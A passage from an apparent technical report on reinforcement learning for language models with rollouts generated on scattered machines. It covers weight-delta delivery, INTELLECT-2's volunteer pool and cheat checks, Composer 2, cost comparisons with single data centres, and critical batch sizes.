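| System | 30 billion parameters | 235 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ByteCheckpoint | 368 seconds | 2,837 seconds |
| PULSE | 104 seconds | 793 seconds |
| AReaL-DTE | 36 seconds | 209 seconds |
| NeMo-DCR | 5 seconds | 29 seconds |

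PULSE was only about 3.6 times as fast as ByteCheckpoint, although it sent a small fraction of the data. Most of its time probably went into building and applying the deltas. NeMo-DCR does much of this work while data is being sent. NVIDIA tested its competitors' systems itself, so the developers of those systems might have got better results. Jiang and colleagues estimate that with 32 learning chips, sending full copies becomes faster than sending deltas on connections above about 200 gigabits per second.

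### Crossing the slow link once

Generators near each other can share a single download. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TensorHub* with a 9-billion-parameter model at ByteDance. The learner was in one data centre and four generators were in another, and each machine had a 200-gigabit connection between the two. When every generator downloaded its own full copy, each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds in a 68-second training step.

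With TensorHub, one generator fetched the weights from the other data centre and the rest copied them over the local network. The first generator waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds, and the training step fell to 60 seconds. In a further test, the generators' data centre received a spare copy of the weights in the background, which cut the first generator's wait to 0.21 seconds.

TensorHub still sends full copies, and the connection in this test was very fast. Sending the 20 gigabytes of weights over a 1-gigabit connection would take at least 160 seconds, so widely scattered generators need deltas as well. A single machine in somebody's home also has no nearby machines to copy from. But sharing downloads reduces how much the learner has to upload. It would have to upload 640 gigabytes to send a 640-megabyte delta directly to each of 1,000 generators, and object storage or relay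 machines can send most of that instead.

ROSE uses both deltas and relay machines to run rollouts on chips that normally answer customers' requests. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic, these chips used only 18.9 percent of their computing capacity on average. The spare capacity varies with demand, so a borrowed chip must be able to fetch the latest weights without interrupting the others. Gao and colleagues report that delivering the weights took at most 20 seconds on a 20-gigabit connection.

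### When deltas stop being small

A higher learning rate makes deltas larger. The formula predicts that 8 percent of weights near 0.02 would change per update at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 82 percent at 10⁻⁴. Deltas would save little in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, where Miahi and Belilovsky put learning rates at 100 to 1,000 times those of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs smaller steps, and in their experiments it became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

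The delta grows roughly in proportion to the number of changed weights, so sending it saves less data when more weights change. In NVIDIA's test with a 120-billion-parameter model, the delta was 2.4 percent as large as the full checkpoint when 3 percent of the weights changed, and 3.8 percent when 5 percent changed. If half the weights changed, the delta would be a large fraction of a full copy, and the machines would also have to build and apply it.

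Many generators use 8-bit weights, whose effect on deltas is uncertain. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that only about 0.3 percent of weights would change per update, because an 8-bit format has fewer possible values. But these formats often store one scaling factor for a whole group of weights, and Jiang and colleagues point out that a change in this factor can alter many of the converted values. Neither team tested deltas with 8-bit generators.

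The choice of optimizer may matter too. AdamW keeps each step near or below the learning rate, however large the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that their results may not carry over to other optimizers, such as Muon.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters make updates small in a different way. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of additional numbers. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

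W + B × A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. The adapter has r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 numbers, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in the matrix itself. If every matrix in a 14-gigabyte model had this shape, the adapter for the whole model would be about 110 megabytes, almost the same size as PULSE's average delta. A rank-1 adapter would be about 7 megabytes.

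An adapter stays the same size whatever the learning rate, and the learner doesn't have to search for changed weights. Recovery is also simpler, because a generator that has been offline for a hundred updates needs only the latest adapter and the original model. But an adapter can make only changes of rank r or lower to each matrix. If training requires higher-rank changes, developers have to either raise r and send more data, or train all the weights and send deltas.

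## Which models have been trained with rollouts from scattered machines?

The two best-documented examples are INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on rollouts from volunteers' machines. Composer 2, a programming model with about a trillion parameters, was trained on rollouts generated in American and European data centres. The learner stayed in one place for INTELLECT-2 and apparently for Composer 2. Researchers have also tested this arrangement on smaller models and compared its cost with that of using a single data centre.

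### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, a company that builds software for pooled computing, released INTELLECT-2 on 11 May 2025. *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) describes the model as the first of its size to be trained with reinforcement learning on machines around the world. The company started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and trained it further on 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 Python programming problems. Epoch AI puts the number of participating machines at more than 800.

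In the pool described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer's machine checked a central server to see which training step still needed rollouts, generated and scored some, and uploaded them as a file. Trusted machines called validators had to approve the file before the learner could use it. If the file failed, the system penalised the volunteer and removed the machine from the pool. Once the learner had 4,096 usable rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems, it split them into eight batches and made eight updates.

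Machines could join or leave at any time. A slow machine simply contributed fewer rollouts.

### Checking strangers' rollouts

A volunteer who earns credit for rollouts can use less computing power by running a smaller model or a compressed version of the right one. Prime Intellect checks for this with a method called TOPLOC. As the volunteer's machine generates text, it records a short fingerprint of the model's internal state every 32 tokens. A validator then runs the finished text through the correct weights and compares the fingerprints. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between chips but detects a different or compressed model.

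Checking processes all the tokens of a text together, as prefill does, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. Recording the fingerprints slows generation by about 1 percent. Validators also check only a random sample of the files. If they checked one file in ten, a volunteer who submitted 20 false files would have a 12 percent chance of avoiding detection.

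Fingerprints alone would miss some kinds of cheating. A volunteer could generate the text with a small model and then run it through the large one to get the right fingerprints. But the large model would give many of those tokens a very low probability, so the validators check the distribution of token probabilities. To stop volunteers from cutting rollouts short, the validators also reject any text that ends before the length limit unless the model gave the ending token a probability above 10 percent. Volunteers can't pick easy problems either, because a formula assigns problems based on the machine's address, the step number and the number of files the machine has already submitted.

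Scoring looks like the weak point. The volunteers' machines ran the programs the model wrote, then reported the scores. The validators checked that each score was within the permitted range, but Jaghouar and colleagues don't list regrading the answers among the checks, so a volunteer could apparently have reported a wrong answer as correct.

### Delivering weights to volunteers

Prime Intellect sent full copies of the weights, 62 gigabytes each, through a system called SHARDCAST. The learner uploaded each version in pieces to relay servers, and generators could start downloading before the relays had the whole file. Each generator chose among the relays at random, favouring those that had been fast and reliable. It then compared a checksum of the assembled file with the learner's. If the two didn't match, it skipped that version, because a second download would probably finish too late to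 be useful.

Generators could have reduced the load on the relays by passing pieces to each other. Prime Intellect decided against this because it would have revealed volunteers' internet addresses to strangers, who could then have attacked their machines.

Delivering the weights took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, collecting enough checked rollouts took another 29 minutes, for a total of 43 minutes. The learner took about 21 minutes per step, so it used rollouts from weights two steps old. Each step included eight updates, so the rollouts were 16 to 23 updates old. Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues had tested delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that its reward rose as in synchronous training.

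Instability was a bigger problem than delay. Ordinary clipping lets through very large importance ratios on tokens from failed rollouts, and these made the gradients jump, so Jaghouar and colleagues capped the ratio at 4. They also shrank large gradients, which postponed collapse but didn't prevent it. In their preliminary runs, the randomness of the policy's choices fell at first, then rose after about 150 steps until the model collapsed. QwQ-32B was less stable than another model built on the same base, possibly because of its earlier reinforcement learning.

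### Four times as much generation, modest gains

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much computing as learning, and elsewhere round this to four. The learner discarded groups in which every rollout received the same reward, and the generators kept producing rollouts until the learner had a full batch. But if the figure counts arithmetic performed, the generators must have produced more than 13 rollouts for each one used. That seems high, even though Prime Intellect had selected the problems with a weaker 7-billion-parameter model and many of them were probably easy for QwQ-32B. The figure may instead reflect the chips' capacity, much of which sits idle during generation.

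The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues attributed the small gain to the starting model, which had already had so much reinforcement learning that it was hard to improve broadly. They expected larger gains from a newer base model, such as Qwen3, or from better tasks. They attributed the lower IFEval score to training only on mathematics and programming. The model also failed to learn to match the length of its reasoning to a number of tokens set in the prompt, a skill Prime Intellect had added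 to the training.

The explanation is plausible, since reward on the training problems did rise significantly. INTELLECT-2 shows that reinforcement learning can work with rollouts from volunteers, but it gives little evidence of how much such a run can improve a model.

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Epoch AI describes it as a larger run that also used asynchronous reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks its success helps make larger scattered runs possible. It also suggests that a company with access to a big enough cluster will use the cluster, even if it has already built the software for a volunteer pool.

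### Composer 2

Composer 2 is a model for programming agents from Cursor, the company that makes the Cursor code editor. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a much larger run on professional hardware. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks like those Cursor's customers bring.

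Cursor split its reinforcement learning system into separate services for training the model, generating rollouts, running sandboxes and evaluating the model. The system used graphics chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Another company, Fireworks AI, helped run the generators on clusters in the United States and Europe. The technical report refers to a single training cluster, which implies that the training took place in one location.

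After every training step, the learner uploaded a weight delta to Amazon's cloud storage. The deltas were a few gigabytes, compared with about 2 terabytes for a full copy of the model at two bytes per weight. Each generating cluster downloaded the deltas and rebuilt the weights itself, so it needed no direct connection to the learner. Generators could also switch to new weights partway through a rollout.

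Besides text, Cursor's rollouts included a record of which experts (parts of the model) the generator had used for each token in every layer. The learner normally used the same experts, so that rounding differences wouldn't send a token to different ones. For a model that picks 8 experts in each of 60 layers, this record adds 480 numbers per token, or about a kilobyte at two bytes each. A rollout of 10,000 tokens would then take up about 10 megabytes instead of 80 kilobytes, which is still small enough for an ordinary connection.

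Each sandbox was a complete virtual computer, with a browser if the task needed it. One cluster could manage hundreds of thousands of sandboxes and start more than 500 per second. Cursor saved the state of unfinished rollouts and their sandboxes so a crash wouldn't waste hours of work. Both the generating service and the sandbox service had partial or complete outages during the run, and the training job survived them.

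Cursor doesn't give the ratio of generating to learning chips, but one design choice suggests that generation limited the system's overall speed. The learner used the same 4-bit number format as the generators for the forward pass, so that the two would calculate similar probabilities. For the backward pass, which only the learner performs, Cursor chose a slower, more precise format because this step wasn't the bottleneck.

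Composer 2 improved much more than INTELLECT-2 did. These are the scores Cursor measured:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Kimi's developers report higher scores for their model, 50.8 on Terminal-Bench and 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Compared with those scores, the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, built from its engineers' coding sessions, and Cursor trained Composer 2 for that kind of work. The gains also include the effect of the extra pretraining, so the table doesn't show how much came from reinforcement learning.

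### Comparisons with a single data centre

Neither company published a comparison with the same run in one data centre, but the papers on three research systems include one. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rented gaming cards to generate rollouts for a learner in a data centre. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) spread generators over several countries. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used preemptible cloud machines, which cost less because the provider can take them back at any time.

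| | Parameters | Learner | Generators | Links | Compared with a centralised run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | One trusted cluster | Volunteers' machines | Internet, about 590 megabits per second | – |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | One cluster (implied) | Clusters in the US and Europe | Cloud storage | – |
| ECHO-2 | 4–32 billion | One data centre | Rented gaming cards | About 100 megabits per second per machine | 33–36% cheaper at 8 billion, 4.6% cheaper at 32 billion |
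| AuroraRL | 4–14 billion | One site, usually in the US | One to four regions | 0.5–1 gigabit per second | 1–9% slower, 21–59% more tokens per dollar |
| RLBoost | 8–32 billion | One reserved cluster | Preemptible cloud machines | Cloud network | 1.5–2 times as fast, 28–49% more tokens per dollar |

As far as the developers describe them, each of the five learners ran in a single location. Song and colleagues state that INTELLECT-2 spread its learning, as well as its rollouts, across volunteers' machines, but Jaghouar and colleagues' own account contradicts this.

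ECHO-2 saves money because gaming cards rent for less than data-centre chips, so the saving would shrink if data-centre chips became cheaper. Song and colleagues paid $3.06 an hour for each Nvidia A100 in Google's cloud, but only $0.35 for an RTX 5090 gaming card on a rental marketplace. The centralised system used eight A100s for both learning and rollouts, while ECHO-2 used four for learning and gaming cards for rollouts. A step took 1,631 seconds with ECHO-2, compared with 1,508 seconds with the synchronous centralised system.

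The saving was much smaller in the 32-billion-parameter test, where the total bill was $1,914 with Prime Intellect's software and $1,826 with ECHO-2. Both systems used eight H100s for learning. For generation, Prime Intellect's software used ten more H100s on a fast local network, while ECHO-2 used 76 gaming cards on slow links. This is also the closest thing to a controlled test of INTELLECT-2, because it used the same starting model and the tasks from one of Prime Intellect's two runs. The reward rose at about the same rate in both systems over 100 steps, which suggests that scattering the generators did not cause INTELLECT-2's modest gains.

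Slow delivery also increases the number of generators a learner needs. If the learner uses R rollouts per step, takes time T for each step, and publishes new weights every κ steps, and delivery takes time D, Song and colleagues' rule is:

rollouts per second needed ≥ κR ÷ (κT − D)

In their 8-billion-parameter tests, T was about 27 minutes, and D was 24 minutes in one experiment. With new weights every two steps, the pool has to generate rollouts 1.8 times as fast as it would with instant delivery. Sending weights every five steps lowers this to 1.2 times, but the rollouts become staler. The rule overestimates the speed needed because it ignores rollouts generated while new weights are on their way. Still, when Song and colleagues varied the number of generators, the learner stopped waiting at close to the predicted number. Training was stable with rollouts up to 6 steps old but failed when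 the limit was raised to 11.

ECHO-2's generators passed weights along in chains, the method Prime Intellect had rejected. This cut delivery time from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds in a pool of nine machines, and the advantage grows with the size of the pool. It is a reasonable choice for rented machines under one operator, but if one machine in a chain fails, those behind it receive their weights late.

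AuroraRL instead made each delivery smaller. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it sent deltas of 202 megabytes rather than full copies of 15.6 gigabytes. When Ruan and colleagues spread four generators over Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland, output was 13.7 percent lower with deltas, and 83 percent lower with full copies, than with all four in Canada. AuroraRL also gives faster machines more work, which raised output by 26 to 36 percent over equal shares in a pool of two types of chip.

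Ruan and colleagues estimated the performance of a single data centre without running it, by taking timings from the scattered run and replacing the delivery times with those of a fast network. The scattered run's 59 percent advantage in tokens per dollar for the 14-billion-parameter model also depends on how providers rent out clusters. The scattered chips were worth about 12 H100s, but clusters came in blocks of eight, so the centralised run's cost was based on 16. Based on exactly 12, the advantage would have been about 19 percent, close to the 21 percent for the smaller model.

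RLBoost's improvement in tokens per dollar is more informative than its speed gain, which is unsurprising because it added preemptible machines to a cluster that otherwise worked alone. Wu and colleagues kept training synchronous. At the start of each step, the learner's own chips generate rollouts while the preemptible machines fetch the new weights. The chips then switch to learning, and their unfinished rollouts move to the preemptible machines. The system collects rollouts token by token, so when the provider takes a machine back, another can continue from the last token.

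### How much computing could join a pool?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centres each had the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Much of the rest may sit idle for long periods, but a pool could use only part of it.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will reach the scale of the largest training runs this decade. The largest active network it found, Templar, sustained about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, around 300 times less than a leading data centre. Scattered training projects had been growing about twentyfold a year and the largest conventional runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, the scattered projects would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI expects them to run short of machines first.

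Epoch AI estimates from two precedents that scattered networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that speed would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network, whose participants earn money, has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same investment in AI chips would pay for a site of about a gigawatt, large enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Frontier companies are unlikely to join scattered networks, because they can afford more efficient data centres of their own.

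These estimates are for pools that do all the training. A pool that only generates rollouts can be smaller and still useful. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, Folding@home's peak equals about 2,400 H100s. By the earlier estimate of 1.9 generating chips per learning chip, that could supply rollouts to nearly 1,300 learning chips. But ECHO-2 needed 7.6 gaming cards to replace one H100. At that rate, volunteers would need about 2.3 million cards to match the 300,000 H100-equivalents at one of the largest sites.

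Large models also fit poorly on volunteers' machines. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model the size of Composer 2 takes up 520 gigabytes, so it would need 17 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, not counting memory for caches. Every generator also needs all the weights, so a developer who wants to keep a model secret can't use strangers' machines to run it.

A company that generates rollouts on its own idle serving chips, which normally answer customers' requests, avoids most of these problems. It doesn't have to check for cheating or reveal its weights, and its machines can already run large models. Wu and colleagues note that companies keep spare chips for surges in demand, and that these are often spread across many machines with a few on each, which is enough for generation. If a company had 100,000 H100s for serving and could spare a tenth of them, those 10,000 chips would have over four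 times Folding@home's peak computing power. Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks AI falls between using a company's own chips and using the public's, because Cursor had to share its weights with a partner but not with the public.

Pooling also affects regulation. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that the largest models are trained at a few big sites, or at sites joined by dedicated fibre links, which governments can find. If training over the internet became practical at that scale, governments relying on such rules could miss it. Generating rollouts on scattered machines weakens the assumption sooner, because only the learner has to be in one place. In ECHO-2's largest test, the learner had 8 chips and the pool had 76, so counting the chips at each site would have revealed only a small cluster.

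## How many rollouts can one update use?

One update can make good use of several thousand rollouts, and in some runs more than ten thousand. Beyond that, a larger batch still reduces the number of updates a run needs, but the model learns less from each rollout. The limit depends on the learning rate, the task and the number of updates the learner makes with each batch. A pool's generators don't need to produce more rollouts than the learner can use.

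### Tencent's experiment

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wide range of batch sizes at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 4,853 mathematics problems. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, made one update per batch, and gave every run the same chips. The table shows what each run needed to score 77 percent on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025.

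| Rollouts per update | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The counts leave out groups in which every rollout passed or every rollout failed, because the system discarded these before the update.

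Between 1,024 and 8,192 rollouts per update, doubling the batch halved the number of updates needed, so the model learned about as much from each rollout across that range. At 16,384 and 32,768 rollouts per update, it needed 1.6 times as many rollouts in total as at 1,024.

The time fell by 29 percent on the same chips as the number of rollouts rose from 1,024 to 8,192. Generators work more efficiently when they write more rollouts at once, so collecting four times as many took only 2.9 times as long. The learner did not become more efficient in this way, since an update took 101 seconds with 1,024 rollouts and 209 seconds with 2,048.

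### Adjusting the learning rate

These results depend on raising the learning rate along with the batch size. Li, Wang and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large got twice the learning rate.

The reason is that Adam, the type of optimizer they used, divides the gradient by its typical size. As long as most of the gradient is noise, quadrupling the batch halves that size, so the useful part is twice as large after the division. Doubling the learning rate as well makes each update move the weights four times as far in the useful direction, so a quarter as many updates can do the same work.

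In a control run with 2,048 rollouts per update, the team kept the learning rate it had used for 1,024. It needed 204,800 rollouts and 16.9 hours, more than any other run in the experiment. A developer who connects more generators and changes nothing else could therefore slow training.

### How sharp is the limit?

The jump from 1 to 1.6 times as many rollouts looks sudden partly because the team tested the models only at intervals. The smaller-batch runs shared checkpoints about 40,000 rollouts apart, which explains why four of them have the same total. The run with 2,048 rollouts per update had reached only 76.7 percent at update 60 and passed the 77 percent target between updates 60 and 80. The two runs with the largest batches had already reached 79.6 and 78.0 percent when the team tested them, so they may have needed fewer updates than the table shows.

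The formula for the critical batch size, K = Kmin × (1 + Bcrit / B), describes a more gradual change. With Kmin = 3 and Bcrit = 32,768, it matches the 15 updates at 8,192 rollouts and the 6 at 32,768. For the other sizes, with the table's values in parentheses, it gives 9 updates at 16,384 rollouts (12), 99 at 1,024 (120) and 195 at 512 (200).

The noise in the gradients suggests a similar figure. If the gradient had been all noise, doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 rollouts would have reduced its typical length to 0.71 of the previous value. The measured ratio was 0.82, which implies that noise and signal would be equally strong at a batch of about 30,000 rollouts. Both estimates are rough, since the first relies on two runs and the second compares gradients from different policies. In pretraining, the same kind of noise estimate was far too low.

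A batch of this size contains much more text than a pretraining batch. If rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, 8,192 of them would contain 41 million tokens, whereas the critical batch size for the OLMo models levelled off at about 17 million. A likely reason is that the model gets the right answer for every token in pretraining, but only a single score for the thousands of tokens in a rollout.

### Trading rollouts for updates

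Increasing the rollouts per update from 8,192 to 32,768 reduced the number of updates from 15 to 6 but took 60 percent more rollouts in total. With a fixed number of chips, the run took 14.0 hours instead of 8.4. A pool with enough spare chips to keep the time per update the same would finish in two fifths of the time.

That would require four times as many generators and a learner four times as fast. Spare generators alone would not be enough, because at Tencent's rate of about a tenth of a second per rollout, the learner would still spend 3.4 hours on 122,880 rollouts and 5.4 hours on 196,608.

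Fewer updates also mean fewer deliveries of new weights. If each delivery takes 14 minutes, as it did for INTELLECT-2, and training waits for it, the 120 deliveries at 1,024 rollouts per update would take 28 hours, while the 15 deliveries at 8,192 would take 3.5 hours. This saving requires no extra rollouts. Using 32,768 rollouts per update would save another 2.1 hours of delivery, but would add about as much learning time on a learner of the same size.

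### A lower limit at higher learning rates

In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) found a lower limit with a smaller model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with rollouts of at most 3,072 tokens, and collected between 512 and 8,192 rollouts at a time. In most runs, they split each batch into eight parts and made one update with each, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-2. They adjusted the learning rate by the same square-root rule and tried three starting levels.

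| Learning rate for 512 rollouts | Extra rollouts needed with 4,096 | Implied critical batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 40% | 9,300 rollouts |
| 0.000005 | 72% | 4,000 rollouts |
| 0.00001 | 134% | 1,900 rollouts |

The middle column compares the rollouts each batch size needed to reach 15 percent accuracy. For the last column, the team combined several accuracy targets. If a batch eight times as large needs R times as many rollouts, the usual formula gives

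Bcrit = 512 × (8 − R) ÷ (R − 1)

With R at 2.5, this comes to about 1,900. Each batch supplied eight updates, so the critical number of rollouts per update was an eighth of these figures, or about 1,200, 500 and 240.

*Two Clocks* explains that with larger batches, the learner takes fewer, longer steps, and a long step can overshoot. Suppose the error is x² and the learner starts at x = 10. With a small batch, each update reduces x by a quarter, so eight updates bring it down to about 1. With a batch eight times as large, the learner makes a single update eight times as long as the first small one, which takes x from 10 to −10, where the error is as large as before.

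With a learning rate one fifth as high, each small update reduces x by 5 percent. Eight of them bring x to 6.6, and the single long update brings it to 6, so the larger batch now does no harm. In the team's mathematical model, the useful progress from each rollout grows in proportion to the learning rate, but the loss from long steps grows with the square of the learning rate. The critical batch therefore shrinks as the learning rate rises.

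A larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, also needed more rollouts with the larger batch. It needed twice as many, although the team trained it only once at each batch size. For the smaller model, the result was almost the same with a second set of mathematics problems.

### Why the results differ

Tencent's learner made one update per batch, while most runs in *Two Clocks* made eight. By the eighth, the policy had already moved away from the version that generated the rollouts. Li, Quan and colleagues also ran a comparison with one update per batch, in which batches of 4,096 still needed 20 to 45 percent more rollouts than batches of 512. Under the formula, these results imply a critical batch of roughly 8,000 to 11,000 rollouts per update.

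The learning rates differed too. Tencent used 0.000002 for batches of 4,096 rollouts, while *Two Clocks* used three rates of about 0.000003, 0.000014 and 0.000028. The learning rate had a clear effect only with eight updates per batch. With one update, the penalty was no larger at the middle rate than at the lowest.

The two experiments had similar results when their conditions were most alike, with one update per batch and low learning rates. Raising the number of rollouts per update from 512 to 4,096 increased the total number needed by about 43 percent in *Two Clocks* and by 20 percent at Tencent. Tencent's team called its learning curves approximately the same if they stayed within about one percentage point of each other, and curves could meet that standard despite an increase of this size.

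The remaining difference could come from the models, the tasks or the widely spaced checkpoints, but probably not from how the teams counted rollouts. The batches in *Two Clocks* included groups that gave the model no training signal, which would make the critical batch look larger than Tencent's, not smaller.

Neither experiment establishes the maximum, because both teams set the learning rate for larger batches with a rule instead of searching for the best value at each size. In *Two Clocks*, gradients were so noisy that an update could have used more than 60,000 rollouts if noise were the only limit, but the long steps caused problems before batches reached that size. Better tuning might therefore allow larger batches, although shorter steps would save fewer updates.

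### Starting small

In *Two Clocks*, larger batches made training more stable only when the algorithm used clipping. Without clipping, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 rollouts with batches of either 512 or 4,096, which was 648 updates for the smaller batches and 56 to 80 for the larger ones. With clipping, the small-batch runs lasted for roughly twice as many rollouts, and the large-batch runs did not collapse within the budget of 98,304 rollouts unless the team raised the learning rate above the value the rule gave.

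The team therefore tried using batches of 512 for the first 24,600 rollouts, then switching to 4,096 or 8,192. The resulting models nearly matched those from the best constant batch size, 1,536, even though three quarters of their rollouts came from large batches. Switching after 25,000 to 74,000 rollouts worked about equally well, but switching after 12,000 lost some of the early advantage.

A pool could follow the same schedule. It would need few generators at first and could add the rest after the switch, once it had found and tested enough machines.

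### Longer tasks

Long tasks may be able to use larger batches. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured gradient noise in simulations of a swinging pendulum and a running robot. They calculated the batch size at which noise and signal are equally strong. When they lengthened each attempt from 5 actions to 200, that batch size rose from 13 to 533 attempts for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot.

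An attempt gets one score however long it is, so it is harder to tell which actions deserved credit in a long attempt. Wei and colleagues show that the noise grows at most in proportion to the number of actions if scores always lie between 0 and 1. A programming agent that takes hundreds of actions might therefore need more rollouts per update than a model that solves a mathematics problem. But the measurements come from tiny networks controlling simple machines, and nobody has run Tencent's experiment on hour-long agent tasks.

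Xiaomi used 25,088 rollouts per update for MiMo-V2.6, mostly on tool-using tasks, which fits this expectation. That is three times the largest batch that was efficient for Tencent's model, but Xiaomi's choice alone doesn't show that a smaller batch would have done worse.

Wei and colleagues also trained language models with different batch sizes. On mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got its best average score under GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per update, and using 4,096 did not improve it. This result probably understates the limit, because they used the same learning rate for every batch size.

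The choice of algorithm can reduce the number of rollouts an update needs. PPO, an older method than GRPO, trains a value model, which makes the gradient less noisy. Wei and colleagues compared the two on tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512 and took about a quarter of the chip time. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the two methods scored about the same, and GRPO used 18 to 29 percent less computing because it had no value model to train. Each agent was trained only once, but if the pattern holds, PPO is more useful to a developer with few generators than to one with a large pool.

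### More problems or more attempts?

An update can get 8,192 rollouts from eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems or from 256 attempts at each of 32. *IsoCompute Playbook* examines how to divide a fixed number of rollouts three ways:

total rollouts = attempts per problem × problems per update × number of updates

With about a million rollouts and 32 problems per update, the choices include:

| Attempts per problem | Rollouts per update | Updates |
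|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 64 |

The experiments used about 120,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, and their main subject was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One set of mathematics problems was fairly easy for this model, which solved each of them in 30 to 60 percent of its attempts before training. On these problems, the model improved fastest at first with small groups of attempts per problem, but then levelled off, and larger groups gave better results as the budget grew. At the largest budgets, 512 attempts per problem worked best, and 2,048 did no better. With 32 problems per update, 512 attempts per problem comes to 16,384 rollouts.

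The hard problems were ones the model solved in at most about 6 percent of its attempts. The best group size for these was smaller, and groups of 512 attempts gave a worse final result. With a limited budget, very large groups use many rollouts on problems the model cannot solve yet. Smaller groups allow more updates, and the model makes progress on the problems within its reach.

The extra training attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems, so it solved more of them in all four test attempts. It also solved more of the hard problems at least once. Larger groups spread progress more evenly across problems. When a model trains on many problems together, an update that helps with one can undo progress on another, and some problems ended up unsolved even in the easy set.

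On the easy set, changing the number of attempts per problem shifted the score by up to 9.2 percent, while changing the number of problems per update shifted it by 1.9 percent. On the hard set, the figures were 3.1 and 2.2 percent.

Tencent's results seem to contradict this. With 1,024 rollouts per update, the model learned equally well from 128 problems with 8 attempts each and from 64 problems with 16. But Tencent counted only rollouts from groups with mixed results, whereas *IsoCompute Playbook* counts every rollout generated, which favors larger groups because they waste fewer. Tencent also compared only groups of 8 and 16, far smaller than the groups that did best on large budgets.

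Having fewer training problems lowers the limit. With 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, and at 512 the model began to overfit, improving on the training problems but getting worse on new ones. Developers who want to use a large pool of computers therefore need more problems too.

The pattern also appears outside mathematics. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to detect posts that break the company's rules. Performance rose smoothly with the number of rollouts, then levelled off.

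The *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the best number of rollouts per update grows with the total budget, so a large pool can put part of its extra capacity into bigger batches instead of more updates. However, its experiments trained only on fresh rollouts. A scattered pool usually has to use stale ones, which might change the best split between batch size and number of updates.

### How many chips can generate rollouts?

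The batch size makes it possible to estimate how many chips can usefully generate rollouts for one learner. Suppose each update uses B rollouts of L tokens, and the system generates k rollouts for every one it uses. The generators then have to write k × B × L tokens per update, at 2N operations each for a model with N active parameters. If updates are t seconds apart, a chip with peak speed F and utilisation u performs u × F × t operations between them. Therefore:

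generating chips = (k × B × L × 2N) ÷ (u × F × t)

Here is an example:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
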